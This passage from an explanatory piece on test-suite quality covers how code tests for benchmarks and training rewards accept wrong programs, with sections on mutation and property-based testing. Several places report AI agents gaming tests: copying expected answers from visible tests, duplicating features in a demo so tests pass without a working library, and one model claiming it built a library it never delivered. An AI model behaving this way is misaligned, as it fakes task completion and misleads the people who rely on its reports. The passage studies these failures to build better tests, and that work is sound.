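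He et al. evaluated the resulting tests on programs whose correctness they knew from the official contest tests. They report *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct programs that the tests accept (1 minus the false rejection rate). On average, precision was 11.22 percentage points higher than with existing tests, and recall was 11.03 points higher. The table compares HardTestGen with CodeContests and with TACO, a dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly.

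| Who wrote the programs | TACO: precision / recall | CodeContests: precision / recall | HardTestGen: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| Human contestants | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

Precision improved most for the small model, especially on hard problems, where it was 55.9% compared with TACO's 17.8%. Much of the improvement came from inputs aimed at flawed programs. With only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote out directly, the small model's precision was 42.4%. Adding random inputs and inputs for particular answers raised it to 64.7%, and adding those aimed at flawed programs raised it to 79.2%. Recall fell by less than one percentage point overall.

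For programs written by humans, HardTestGen's precision was slightly below TACO's. He et al. point out that less skilled programmers write more programs that are correct but slow. Timeouts accounted for 30.0% of the models' failures and 14.9% of the humans', so large inputs can expose a smaller share of the failures in human programs. Precision also depends on the share of submissions that are correct, which is one reason the same tests have much higher precision on GPT-4o's programs than on the small model's.

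He et al. write in their introduction that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. This figure matches, and probably comes from, the AlphaCode team's hand check of 50 problems, so it describes one 2022 model's programs and is not a fixed property of APPS. He et al. also found that a small model learned more when their tests supplied the training reward than when TACO's tests did.

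### Inputs that break the problem's own rules

AlphaCode's extra tests had a flaw that the hand check was unlikely to reveal. The team kept an input if 30 correct programs agreed on the output, but correct programs can agree on an input that the problem forbids. In the coin task, an altered input might have coins of 2 and 5 and an amount of 3, which those coins can't make. The problem always includes a coin of 1, so a correct program doesn't need to handle this case and might return −1, return a huge number or crash. If all 30 programs return −1, another correct program that crashes will fail the test.

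For *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write validators for the CodeContests problems, ran them on the dataset's 1.18 million generated tests, and found that only 67.1% were valid. They then ran 1.72 million human submissions, already labelled correct or incorrect, against the tests for 10,166 of the problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of both the correct and the incorrect submissions. They attribute this to invalid inputs and to problems with several valid answers, where CodeContests accepted only the answer on file.

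These problems would have looked fine to the AlphaCode team because it examined only programs that had passed, and a test suite that rejects every program accepts no wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues replaced the tests using two cooperating language-model agents. One writes a program that generates inputs, along with about 20 commands for running it, and the other writes a validator. When an input fails, the validator reports which rule it broke and the first agent fixes its program. The validator can also be wrong, so it must accept the examples in the problem statement. (Experts make these mistakes too: Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect test in the 2007 world finals of the main university programming contest.)

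The smallest version of their dataset has about 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 in CodeContests. Even so, it has over 80% more problems whose tests met the researchers' accuracy threshold for both correct and wrong submissions.

### Tests aimed at one program

A tester who can read a program can look for an input that breaks that specific program. In many Codeforces contests, contestants can "hack" a rival's program that has passed the initial tests by submitting an input on which it fails. A successful hack earns points, and a failed attempt loses them.

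Hort and Moonen, in *Codehacks*, collected records of 1,002,339 attempts by contestants to break accepted programs. Of these, 393,382 succeeded, or about 39% (they give 42.1%, which doesn't match their own counts). Around 15% of the attempts failed because the input broke the problem's rules. The success rate doesn't measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because contestants choose targets they think they can break.

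The Codehacks dataset contains 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems. Another 104,765 hacks are missing because Codeforces abbreviates long inputs. As with AlphaCode's tests, the missing inputs are probably the most useful ones for catching slow programs. The dataset includes source code for only 2,196 of the hacked programs.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, automated the attack. Their agent receives a problem and a submitted program and searches for an input that breaks it. An input counts as a counterexample only if it meets three conditions:

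1. It follows the problem's rules, according to a validator.
2. A trusted reference solution handles it correctly.
3. The target program fails on it by giving a wrong answer, crashing, or using too much time or memory.

The first condition prevents the agent from breaking correct programs with illegal inputs. The second guards against errors in the expected output, which the language model never writes itself.

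The agent first tries to get illegal inputs past the validator and looks for unusual legal inputs that the validator rejects. It then checks the program that judges outputs for the same two kinds of error. Shi and colleagues had people step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on very difficult problems. Next, the agent reads the target program, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected weaknesses, and writes code to generate a large input if exposing a weakness requires one.

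Some programs compare long strings by their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the text. If there are a billion possible hashes, two different random strings share one about once in a billion times, so random tests will practically never expose the shortcut. But somebody who reads the code can compute the same hashes and look for two different strings with the same hash. Among about 37,000 random strings, there is an even chance that two share a hash, and for many hash functions a mathematical method finds a match directly. About 0.4% of the submissions used hashes this way, and CodeHacker broke them all.

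Shi and colleagues added the successful inputs to the CodeContests+ tests for 2,000 problems. The share of wrong submissions that the tests rejected rose from 85.72% to 96.31% on problems with one correct output, and from 84.04% to 96.05% on problems that need a special program to judge the output. The share of wrong submissions that passed therefore fell from about 15% to about 4%. The tests still accepted about 96% of correct submissions.

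The improvement is probably smaller for new programs, because the agent wrote the new tests to catch known wrong submissions that the old tests had accepted, and the measured improvement includes those submissions. When Shi and colleagues scored newly generated programs with the stronger tests, the models' scores fell by only 1.7 to 3.5 points. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. So between 2% and 7% of the programs that had passed the old tests failed the new ones, with weaker models at the higher end.

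Finding these inputs is also difficult for the attacker. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of the target programs with reasoning on and 24% with it off, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that a program is correct.

### An audit of AtCoder's official tests

Most of the tests above are substitutes, because contest sites rarely publish their own in full. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined tests that contest organisers wrote. They used 106 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and 20,375 accepted C++ programs, with up to 200 per problem.

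OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. The researchers gave it the problem statement and one accepted human solution, but not the official tests or the programs they would check. The expected outputs were those that a majority of eight accepted solutions agreed on. A language model wrote a validator for each problem from the statement alone, and the researchers used the validator only if it accepted every official input.

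These tests flagged 736 programs that the official tests had not caught. Xie and colleagues then tried to clear them:

| Step | Programs removed | Programs left |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the agent's tests | | 736 |
| The failure did not reproduce reliably | 7 | 729 |
| A larger group of accepted programs sided with the flagged one | 125 | 604 |
| The output differed only by rounding | 15 | 589 |

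The 589 programs are 2.9% of those checked and come from 74 of the 106 problems. Of the 589, 545 give wrong answers and 44 crash. Almost a fifth of the reproducible flags (140 of 729) were false alarms. In the third row, 123 of the 125 come from a single problem on which the eight reference solutions disagreed with most accepted programs, so even eight human solutions can produce a wrong expected output.

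As a further check, a language model wrote new reference solutions without seeing the earlier expected outputs, and none of the 589 findings changed. Four other coding agents went through the same process, and the five together found 906 wrong programs, or 4.4% of the sample. One of the researchers reviewed 203 of these by hand and overturned none. The researchers had drawn 202 of the 203 at random, and from those they calculate that at most 1.87% of the findings are false, at 95% confidence.

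Xie and colleagues discarded another 1,094 programs, more than they kept, because the validators rejected as illegal every input that broke them.

They warn against treating 2.9% as a rate for the whole site, since the sample covers only 8.9% of the accepted C++ programs for these problems. The figure is also a minimum, because some wrong programs may have passed the agents' tests too. Hort and Moonen describe an earlier audit that used random tests and found wrong programs among those accepted for 43.1% of 939 AtCoder problems.

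The official tests were still the best single suite. They caught 93.6% of 26,682 programs with known bugs, compared with 91.9 to 93.2% for the agents' tests and 82.7% for the same number of random tests. Codex's tests missed 1,136 wrong programs that the official ones caught, so a developer who has both suites should run both.

The audited programs were by human contestants, and the rate could be much higher for a policy that rarely solves the problems it attempts.

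### The methods compared

Xie and colleagues also compared several ways of making tests, using 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026, which are too recent for the test-writing model to have seen in training. Of 1,964 attempts by various models, 596 passed the examples in the problem statements, but at least 63 of those were wrong. The table shows the share of these 63 programs that each method catches with 50 inputs per problem, or with all its inputs if it has fewer.

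| How the tests were made | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|
| Examples in the problem statement | 0% |
| Simple random generator | 45.3% |
| Altered inputs, as in CodeContests | 50.5% |
| Altered inputs based on a model's suggestions, as in EvalPlus | 71.1% |
| Generator and validator, as in CodeContests+ | 80.9% |
| Coding agent (Claude Code) | 95.2% |

The examples score 0% because all 63 programs had passed them. Altering inputs in the style of AlphaCode did only slightly better than random inputs, but this comparison puts the method at a slight disadvantage. The original altered hidden tests as well as examples, and only the examples were available here.

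The percentages are useful for ranking the methods but not as absolute rates. A program counted as wrong only if at least one method caught it, so any wrong program that every method missed is left out of the percentages. The margin between the agent and CodeContests+ is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 33 points.

Xie and colleagues separately compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without the ability to run code on 19 of the problems. It caught 66.5% of wrong programs when it had to write its tests in one go, without finding out whether its inputs were legal, and 90.3% when it worked as an agent that could run code and revise.

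### Tests that reject correct programs

Precision can stay high even when tests reject many correct programs, so someone who looked only at accepted programs could easily miss the problem. In the earlier example, where 40% of submissions were correct, precision was 93%. If the tests accepted only half of the correct programs instead of 95%, precision would fall only to 87%.

In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem selection from SWE-bench. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark. For SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

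Tests for a software repair usually come from the project's developers, who wrote them to go with their own fix. Suppose a task requires a function to report an error when its input is empty, and a hidden test also checks for the exact wording of the developers' error message. The task doesn't mention that wording, so a correct repair can fail.

In training, a test like this rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the policy writes eight correct repairs and only two happen to use the expected wording. Training then pushes the policy towards those two and away from the other six, as if the six were wrong. Since all eight repairs work, this comparison teaches the policy to guess the expected wording and nothing about repairing software. A policy that remembers the developers' fix from its training data can reproduce that wording without guessing.

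If the model can see the tests, it can copy the expected answers from them, as Codex and Claude Code did on several of EvilGenie's nine ambiguous problems.

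## How does mutation testing show whether a test suite would reject a fake?

A tester needs wrong programs to measure how often a test suite accepts them. Contest sites have millions, but a newly written task has none. Mutation testing creates them by copying a correct program and making one small change in each copy, called a mutant. If a mutant behaves differently from the original on some allowed input but still passes all the tests, the tests have a gap.

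DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) wrote in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that such small changes might be enough because, in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones. They called this the *coupling effect*. *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (Cummings, 2019) summarises their procedure. Whenever a mutant passes, the tester adds a test that separates it from the correct program, and stops when the tests detect every mutant.

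### Six mutants of the coin program

Suppose the dynamic-programming solution finds each f(a) by setting a running best to infinity and trying the coin values from smallest to largest. For each coin c no larger than a, it replaces the best with f(a − c) + 1 if that is smaller. The table gives six mutants and their outputs on the three visible tests.

| Change to the program | 30 from 1, 5, 10, 25 | 40 from 1, 5, 10, 25 | 11 from 1, 2, 5 | Result |
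|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct program) | 2 | 3 | 3 | passes |
| Add 2 for each coin instead of 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | caught |
| Use a coin only if it is smaller than a | infinity | infinity | infinity | caught |
| Skip the first coin value | 2 | 3 | 4 | caught |
| Skip the last coin value | 3 | 4 | 6 | caught |
| Keep each new number even if it is larger | 2 | 3 | 3 | passes |
| Start the best at a instead of infinity | 2 | 3 | 3 | passes |

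The mutant that starts the best at a turns out to be correct on every allowed input, so no valid test could catch it. Such a mutant is *equivalent* to the original program, and testers leave it out of the *mutation score*:

mutation score = mutants caught / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The three tests catch four of the five remaining mutants, a score of 80%.

The only mutant the tests miss keeps each new number even if it is larger. Each coin that fits overwrites the previous coin's result, so the mutant always uses the largest coin that fits, which is the greedy rule. A tester could find a test that catches it without knowing the greedy rule, by running the mutant and the correct program on random inputs until their outputs differ. They differ for coins of 1, 3 and 4 with the amount 6, and adding that test raises the score to 100%.

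### Mutants that are not wrong

Starting `best` at `a` makes no difference because the coins always include 1. Any amount `a` can be made from `a` coins of value 1, so `f(a)` is never more than `a`. With coins of 2 and 5 and an amount of 3, the mutant and the original would give different outputs, but the task doesn't allow a set of coins without a 1.

Somebody has to check whether each surviving mutant is equivalent to the original program or is a wrong program that the tests missed, because both pass every test. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5 to 20% of mutants are equivalent.

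No software can identify every equivalent mutant. Suppose a program runs some other program Q and then returns 0, and a mutant returns 1 instead. The two are equivalent only if Q never finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every Q. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) conclude in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that no tool can generate, for every program, tests that catch all the non-equivalent mutants, because running those tests would reveal whether any given mutant is equivalent. Many individual cases are still as easy as the coin example.

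### What the method assumes about the programmer

In the coin example, the tester mutates a program known to be correct to examine the tests. Budd and colleagues instead mutate the program whose correctness is in doubt. They assume that a competent programmer wrote it, so either it or a program close to it is correct. Suppose the program passes a set of tests, and every close program that behaves differently fails at least one of them. A correct program would pass them all, so none of those close programs is correct, and the original must be.

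There are usually too many close programs to check, so the tester makes only the smallest changes and relies on the coupling effect for the rest.

In one of Budd and colleagues' examples, this catches an honest mistake. A faulty leap-year program checks whether the year is divisible by 4, 100 and 400, but combines the checks incorrectly and treats every multiple of 4 as a leap year, including 1900. One mutant replaces the check for 100 with "true". A tester who looks for a year on which this mutant gives a different answer won't find one, and so discovers that the check for 100 does nothing.

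The assumption of competence fails for a policy optimized only to pass the tests. Such a policy could write a lookup table that covers the three visible inputs and crashes on anything else. Changing any entry makes one of the three visible tests fail, so those tests have a mutation score of 100% on the table. That score doesn't show that the table is correct, because the tests have ruled out only small changes to it, and a correct program would be very different. Budd and colleagues exclude from their claim programs they call "pathological", meaning those not written by a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task.

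The coupling effect can fail as well. Budd and colleagues prove a version of it for *decision tables*, programs that look up an action from the answers to yes-or-no questions, but only if each rule in the table leads to a different action. They give two four-question tables that break this condition. One acts when the first and third answers agree, and the other when the second and fourth answers agree. Eight tests catch every small mutant of the first table. The second table passes all eight but is wrong on the other eight of the 16 possible inputs.

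### Does a high score mean that the tests catch real bugs?

Budd and colleagues had a skilled tester try to defeat their mutation system for FORTRAN. The tester, who was the same person in most of the experiments, knew about all 25 errors in 11 faulty programs and tried to write tests that caught every mutant but that the faulty programs still passed. He failed for 20 of the errors. Tests chosen to run every branch of the code would have been sure to expose only eight.

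Three of the five errors that got through were omissions, such as a missing step in a calculation. Mutation changes existing code, so it gives the tester little help in noticing missing code. A solution that ignores a whole requirement, like the compilers that did not reject invalid C, has this kind of error. Mutating the reference solution works better here because the reference contains the missing code, which the tester can change or delete.

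*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites research in which detecting mutants correlates with detecting real faults. It also cites a finding that, when the number of tests is held constant, coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) is only weakly related to how well a suite finds faults.

Planted faults can expose weak tests even when a program is correct. In their own study, Sion and April planted 46 faults in three software services, then compared tests written by the AI agent that built each service with tests written by an agent starting from a fresh context. The services were correct before the faults were planted, so passing the builder's tests did not show how weak those tests were. The second agent's tests caught more of the faults but occasionally had a wrong expected output. Using another provider's model for the second agent did not improve the results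 further.

The real faults studied in this kind of research are mostly programmers' mistakes, so a suite that is good at catching them could still accept a program written to get past it.

### A full score for tests that accept a constant

Suppose the tester of the coin task writes three hidden tests:

- coins 1, 5, 10, 25 and amount 16, expected output 3
- coins 1, 2, 5 and amount 8, expected output 3
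- coins 1, 3, 4 and amount 10, expected output 3

These tests catch all five non-equivalent mutants, including the greedy rule, which uses four coins to make 10 (4, 4, 1 and 1). Their mutation score is therefore 100%. But a program that always returns 3 still passes, because every expected output is 3. The score doesn't reflect this weakness because none of the mutants resembles that program.

The tester can fix this by adding likely imitations to the list of mutants. Here, those could be a program that always returns the same answer, a table of the visible inputs and their answers that returns the most common visible answer for any other input, and the greedy rule.

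| Imitation | 16 from 1, 5, 10, 25 | 8 from 1, 2, 5 | 10 from 1, 3, 4 | Three tests | 6 from 1, 3, 4 (new test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | accept | 3, wrong |
| Table of visible inputs, otherwise 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | accept | 3, wrong |
| Greedy rule | 3 | 3 | 4 | reject | 3, wrong |

One more test, with an expected output of 2, catches all three.

A short script can produce the constant and the table for any task that has visible tests. The heuristic takes more thought, because someone has to guess which shortcut a policy might use. The greedy rule was among the original mutants only because the correct program happened to be written so that one small change produced the rule. Without that mutant, the original three visible tests would have scored 100% while accepting the greedy rule.

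The tester should report the imitations separately, because a suite that catches 300 ordinary mutants but accepts all three imitations would still have a combined score of 99%.

The case for adding imitations is an inference from how mutation testing works, and neither Budd and colleagues nor Kiele and colleagues tried adding them. Sion and April mention a related practice in Meta's ACH system, which writes mutants for chosen classes of fault and then writes tests to catch them. Liu and colleagues' reduced set of EvalPlus tests also had to catch wrong programs by other models.

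### Mutants written to pass the tests

Traditional mutation tools follow fixed rules, such as replacing "true" with "false" or changing a number. Kiele and colleagues instead asked language models to write mutants, and showed the models the tests that the mutants had to pass.

Kiele and colleagues used 164 HumanEval tasks and 378 MBPP tasks. For each task, the model received the problem, the correct solution and the benchmark's few original tests. It had one attempt to write a mutant with a subtle bug that those tests would miss. The attempt counted as a success if the mutant passed the original tests but failed at least one of the many tests that EvalPlus adds. They also ran the experiment without showing the model the tests, and compared both sets of results with those of mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python.

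| Source of the mutants | Successes on HumanEval | Successes on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 144 of 164 (87.8%) | 299 of 378 (79.1%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | 87 of 378 (23.0%) |
| mutmut | 126 of 2,841 (4.4%) | 195 of 3,427 (5.7%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of five models. The weakest, GPT-4.1 Mini, succeeded on 32% of the HumanEval tasks when it could see the tests and 5% when it could not.

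The percentages understate mutmut's performance. It generates about 17 mutants per HumanEval task, and its 126 successes are not far below Gemini's 144, though they may be concentrated in fewer tasks. On HumanEval, mutmut needed 54 seconds of computing time per success, and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini needed 37 when shown the tests. Language models save more in human effort, since someone strengthening a test suite has far fewer useless mutants to look through.

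Comparing the two kinds of mutant on the same tests matters more for detecting fakes. Excluding mutants that didn't compile or timed out, HumanEval's original tests caught 1,473 of mutmut's mutants. Another 126 passed those tests but failed EvalPlus's, and 179 passed both sets. The original tests therefore have a mutation score between 83% and 92%, depending on how many of the 179 are equivalent. Yet for 88% of the tasks, Gemini could write a wrong program that the same tests accept.

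These mutants still differ from the fakes that a reward-seeking policy might submit. For the results in the table, the model started from a correct solution, and the prompt told it not to rewrite the function completely or use arbitrary "magic numbers", which seems to rule out lookup tables.

Tests from a wider pool would easily catch most of the successful mutants. In most set-ups, the median successful mutant failed between 10% and 30% of EvalPlus's tests. A program that fails 20% of them would have about an 11% chance of passing 10 drawn at random.

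Kiele and colleagues then gave the models up to two more tries. If a mutant failed an original test, they showed the model the input, the mutant's output and the expected output. This feedback removed most of the protection that came from hiding the tests. Gemini's success rate on HumanEval without being shown the tests rose from 12% to 84%, compared with 98% when it could see them from the start.

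Kiele and colleagues also examined the 65 mutants generated by Gemini that passed both the original tests and EvalPlus's. One researcher classified them by hand and found that only nine were equivalent to the correct solution. Another seven depended on something the task left unclear, such as which value to keep when merging dictionaries that share a key. The other 49 were real bugs. As an example of a gap in the tests, one HumanEval task asks how often one string occurs in another, but EvalPlus never tests it with an empty search string. The exact split is uncertain because only one person labelled the mutants, but passing a large test suite does not show that a mutant is equivalent.

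Showing a model the tests may not be enough. Kiele and colleagues describe earlier work in which adding the tests to the prompt made the mutants slightly worse, and they suspect that telling the model to get past the tests makes the difference.

### Disabling part of a submission

A tester can also change the submitted program to find which parts produce the score. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) did this with code written by GitHub's Copilot coding agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

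The agents had to rebuild a data table, a web component that displays rows and columns, in a different programming framework and deliver it as a reusable library. Ma and colleagues checked the result with 222 tests that click and type in a web browser. A library does nothing in a browser by itself, so the tests operate a demo application that is supposed to use the library.

In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests and see the name and result of each one, but not its code. Eleven of these runs ended with a score of 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and scored 161. The six runs without this access scored between 148 and 189.

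Ma and colleagues then read the code for four features: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. In five of the runs with access, they found 12 cases where the agent had written a feature twice, once in the library and once in the demo. The demo used its own copy instead of the library's.

To confirm this, they replaced the library's code for each of the 12 features with a *no-op*, code that does nothing, and reran the tests for that feature. Every result stayed the same. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed when the library could no longer resize columns.

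An unchanged score can also mean that the tests don't check the disabled feature. Ma and colleagues could rule this out because they had found the second copy in the demo's code and had also disabled three features that the demo did take from the library. In those three cases, passes fell from 29 to 17, from 34 to 19 and from 34 to 27.

The same trick would expose a coin program that contains the full dynamic-programming code but looks up the visible inputs in a table first, because the visible score wouldn't change when a tester disabled the dynamic-programming code. The trick would not expose the greedy rule or a recalled solution, because those programs get their answers from the code that the tester disables.

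It also can't detect missing code. In eight further cases, the library had no working version of the feature, so there was nothing to disable. Ma and colleagues found these cases only by reading the source. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented the table's reusable parts along with sorting, selection and resizing, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

Ma and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, because the tests were fair and the demo behaved as required. They say the agents stopped at what the tests could check. The study covers one task and three runs per model in each set-up, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. It also can't show that access to the tests caused the duplication, because the agents without access delivered no demo for the tests to operate. Ma and colleagues wrote a demo for each of those libraries and made it use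 the library.

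## What can random inputs and general properties catch that fixed tests miss?

For a fixed test, someone has to choose an input and work out the expected output. Property-based testing can avoid both steps. For example, adding a coin value should never increase the minimum number of coins needed to make an amount, but the greedy rule violates this property. It makes 6 with two coins when the values are 1 and 3, but uses three coins when the values are 1, 3 and 4. Even without a reference solution, the tester can tell that at least one of these answers is wrong.

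### A generator, a property and many trials

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes the tool that popularized this approach. QuickCheck tests programs written in Haskell. The tester supplies a *generator*, which is code that produces random inputs, and a *property*, which is a function that runs the program on an input and returns true or false. QuickCheck tries 100 random inputs by default, starting with small ones and gradually allowing larger ones, and reports any input for which the property is false.

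Claessen and Hughes give the example of a function that reverses a list. Joining two lists and reversing the result should give the reverse of the second list followed by the reverse of the first. When they wrote this property with the two halves in the wrong order, QuickCheck found a counterexample on its first try, the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. The mistake was in the property, not the program. They also tested a program for unification, which looks for values of the variables in two expressions that make the expressions identical. QuickCheck found no errors in the program but found some in their properties. They say that getting the specification right was perhaps more work than writing the program.

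Random counterexamples can be large and hard to understand. Andy Gill, an early user, extended QuickCheck to look for a smaller failing input after a failure. Testers now call this *shrinking*, and Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for property-based testing, does it automatically. Suppose the greedy rule first fails when the tester adds a coin of 25 to coins of 1 and 10, with an amount of 30. Its answer rises from 3 coins to 6. The tool might find that the rule still fails with a new coin of 11 instead of 25, and then with an amount of 20 instead of 30. The smallest amount that can expose the greedy rule this way is 6, as in the example above.

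### Three ways to judge an output

The tester still needs a way to judge the outputs on these random inputs. They can be compared with the outputs of a reference solution, which can be slow as long as it is right. Claessen and Hughes had two programs that check whether a set of logical statements is contradictory, and used the simpler one to test the more complicated one. QuickCheck found three bugs, all caused by undocumented assumptions about the input.

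A test can also check a property of a single output. In the coin task, the answer can't be smaller than the amount divided by the largest coin, rounded up. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the amount 6 needs at least two coins because one coin is worth at most 4.

The tester can also check a metamorphic relation between outputs, such as the property about extra coin values. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 paper that presents metamorphic testing as a new approach. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example sin(π − x) = sin(x), which a tester can check without knowing the correct value of either sine. In the coin task, the answer for a + b must also be at most the sum of the answers for a and b, because the coins for a and the coins for b together make a + b.

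These checks differ greatly in how easily they expose the greedy rule. Suppose the coins are 1, 3 and 4, and the tester draws each amount at random from 1 to 100:

| Check | Trials that expose the greedy rule | Chance of exposing it in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as a reference solution | 24% | practically certain |
| Answer is at least the amount divided by 4, rounded up | 0% | none |
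| Adding the 4 to coins of 1 and 3 never raises the answer | 1% | 63% |
| Answer for a + b is at most the sum of the answers for a and b | 6.25% | 99.8% |

The greedy rule is wrong on 24 of the 100 amounts, but the relation about adding the 4 exposes the error only for the amount 6. For 10, the rule uses four coins with or without the 4, so adding the 4 doesn't raise the count, even though three coins would do. The relation about sums fails whenever a and b both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. For example, the greedy rule uses one coin for 3 and two for 7, but four for 10.

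Testers use all three kinds of judgement. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, had a coding agent write tests for ten large programs, including compilers and databases. From a sample of 500 tests, they estimate that 54% mainly checked a single output, 21% compared related runs and 19% compared the program with another implementation.

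### Properties that wrong programs satisfy

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty sorting program that drops repeated elements. Given the list [2, 2], it returns [2], which is in order, so a test that checks only the order accepts it. The test also has to check that the output contains the same elements as the input, the same number of times. For a list of integers, only one output satisfies both properties, so a program that satisfies them on every list is correct.

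It is harder to find a complete set of properties for the coin task. Here are three natural ones, for positive amounts:

- An extra coin value never raises the answer.
- The answer for a + b is at most the sum of the answers for a and b.
- An amount equal to one of the coin values needs one coin.

A program that always returns 1 satisfies all three. Its answer never rises, 1 is less than 1 + 1, and it is right about single coins. The tester can reject it by adding the lower bound from above, the amount divided by the largest coin and rounded up. But then another program could simply return that lower bound:

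| Program | Extra coin | Sum | Single coin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 1 | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies | violates |
| Greedy rule | violates | violates | satisfies | satisfies |
| Returns the lower bound | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |

Adding a coin never makes the largest coin smaller, so the bound never rises. Rounding up a sum never gives more than rounding up its two parts separately and adding the results. Any single coin value divided by the largest coin rounds up to 1. The program satisfies all four properties on every input, so no number of random trials of those properties will expose it. With coins of 1 and 4 and an amount of 6, it returns 2, but the right answer is 3 (4, 1 and 1).

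The tester could require the submission to return the coins themselves, then check that they have allowed values and add up to the amount. The lower-bound program would fail when the allowed values are 1 and 4 and the amount is 6, because no two of those coins make 6. But the greedy rule would pass, because its coins always add up to the amount. For 6 from coins of 1, 3 and 4, it returns 4, 1 and 1. This proves that three coins are enough, and the lower bound proves that at least two are needed, so the answer could still be 2 or 3.

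The recurrence from the dynamic-programming solution, in which f(a) is 1 plus the smallest f(a − c), does determine the answer. The tester can check it by running the submission on a and on a − c for each coin c. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, this check exposes the greedy rule on the same 24 amounts as comparison with a reference solution does. But a tester who knows the recurrence could use it to write a reference solution instead.

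Even this relation guarantees a correct answer only if it holds for all smaller amounts too. With coins of 1 and 4, the lower-bound program satisfies the relation at 6, where both sides are 2. It first violates the relation at 2, where it returns 1 but the relation requires 2.

### Drawing inputs after submission

A policy can't list the test inputs in a table if the tester draws them after the policy has submitted its code. This works only if there are far more possible inputs than a program could store. If the coins were always 1, 5, 10 and 25 and the amounts never exceeded 100, a table of 100 answers would pass every test. The tester also has to draw new inputs for each submission. A generator that always starts from the same random seed produces the same inputs every time, and these are no better protected than ordinary hidden tests.

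Fresh inputs don't help much if the properties are weak. Suppose a program stores the answers to the three visible tests and returns the lower bound for everything else. With coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25, it gets only 17 of the amounts from 1 to 100 right, so comparing it with a reference solution exposes it on 83% of random trials. But it violates the property about extra coins only at the amount 40, and the property about sums for only 11 of the 10,000 pairs of amounts from 1 to 100. With any other set of coins, it satisfies all four properties. A program like this could therefore pass a very large number of random tests of these properties.

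### Rare inputs

Even with a good reference, random trials can miss a fault that appears only on unusual inputs. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list by generating random lists and discarding those that were out of order. In one run of 100 tests, 49 lists were empty and 32 had a single element. A random list of two elements is in order only half the time, and longer lists less often, so most of the lists discarded are long. A function that worked only on lists of at most one element would have passed 81 of those 100 tests.

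They solved this by writing a generator that produces only ordered lists. Their unification tests had a similar problem, since in over 95% of the usable cases one of the two expressions was just a variable, and unification then almost always succeeds. They wrote a generator that starts with one random expression and replaces different parts of it with variables to make two related expressions. This cut the trivial cases to 20–25%.

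A generator can also make coincidences more likely by drawing from a small range. One test in Naziri and colleagues' study checks a function in the database PostgreSQL that returns the value in the nth row of a selected range. The rows are sorted by values that the generator draws from only five numbers and an empty value, so rows often tie, which would rarely happen with random numbers from a wide range. The test also collects the values in the same range with a second PostgreSQL function and compares the two results. In a case with two tied rows followed by a third, the second function found the third row's value, but the first function returned nothing.

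For the coin task, a tester could pick a random k of at least 3, use coins of 1, k and k + 1, and set the amount to 2k. The greedy rule then takes one coin of k + 1 and k − 1 coins of 1, for a total of k coins, when two coins of k would be enough. Every trial exposes the error, but a tester would be unlikely to write this generator without already suspecting the greedy rule.

Some tools, such as JQF and Zest, adjust the generator according to which parts of the code each input runs. This can help reach a faulty branch that ordinary inputs miss. It is unlikely to help with the greedy rule, which runs the same few lines whether its answer is right or wrong.

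Jing and colleagues measured how well language models write generators for rare cases. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that generic random inputs would almost never trigger. An agent received the faulty library and its documentation and had to write Hypothesis tests. A bug counted as found if a test failed on the faulty library and passed after the researchers removed that bug.

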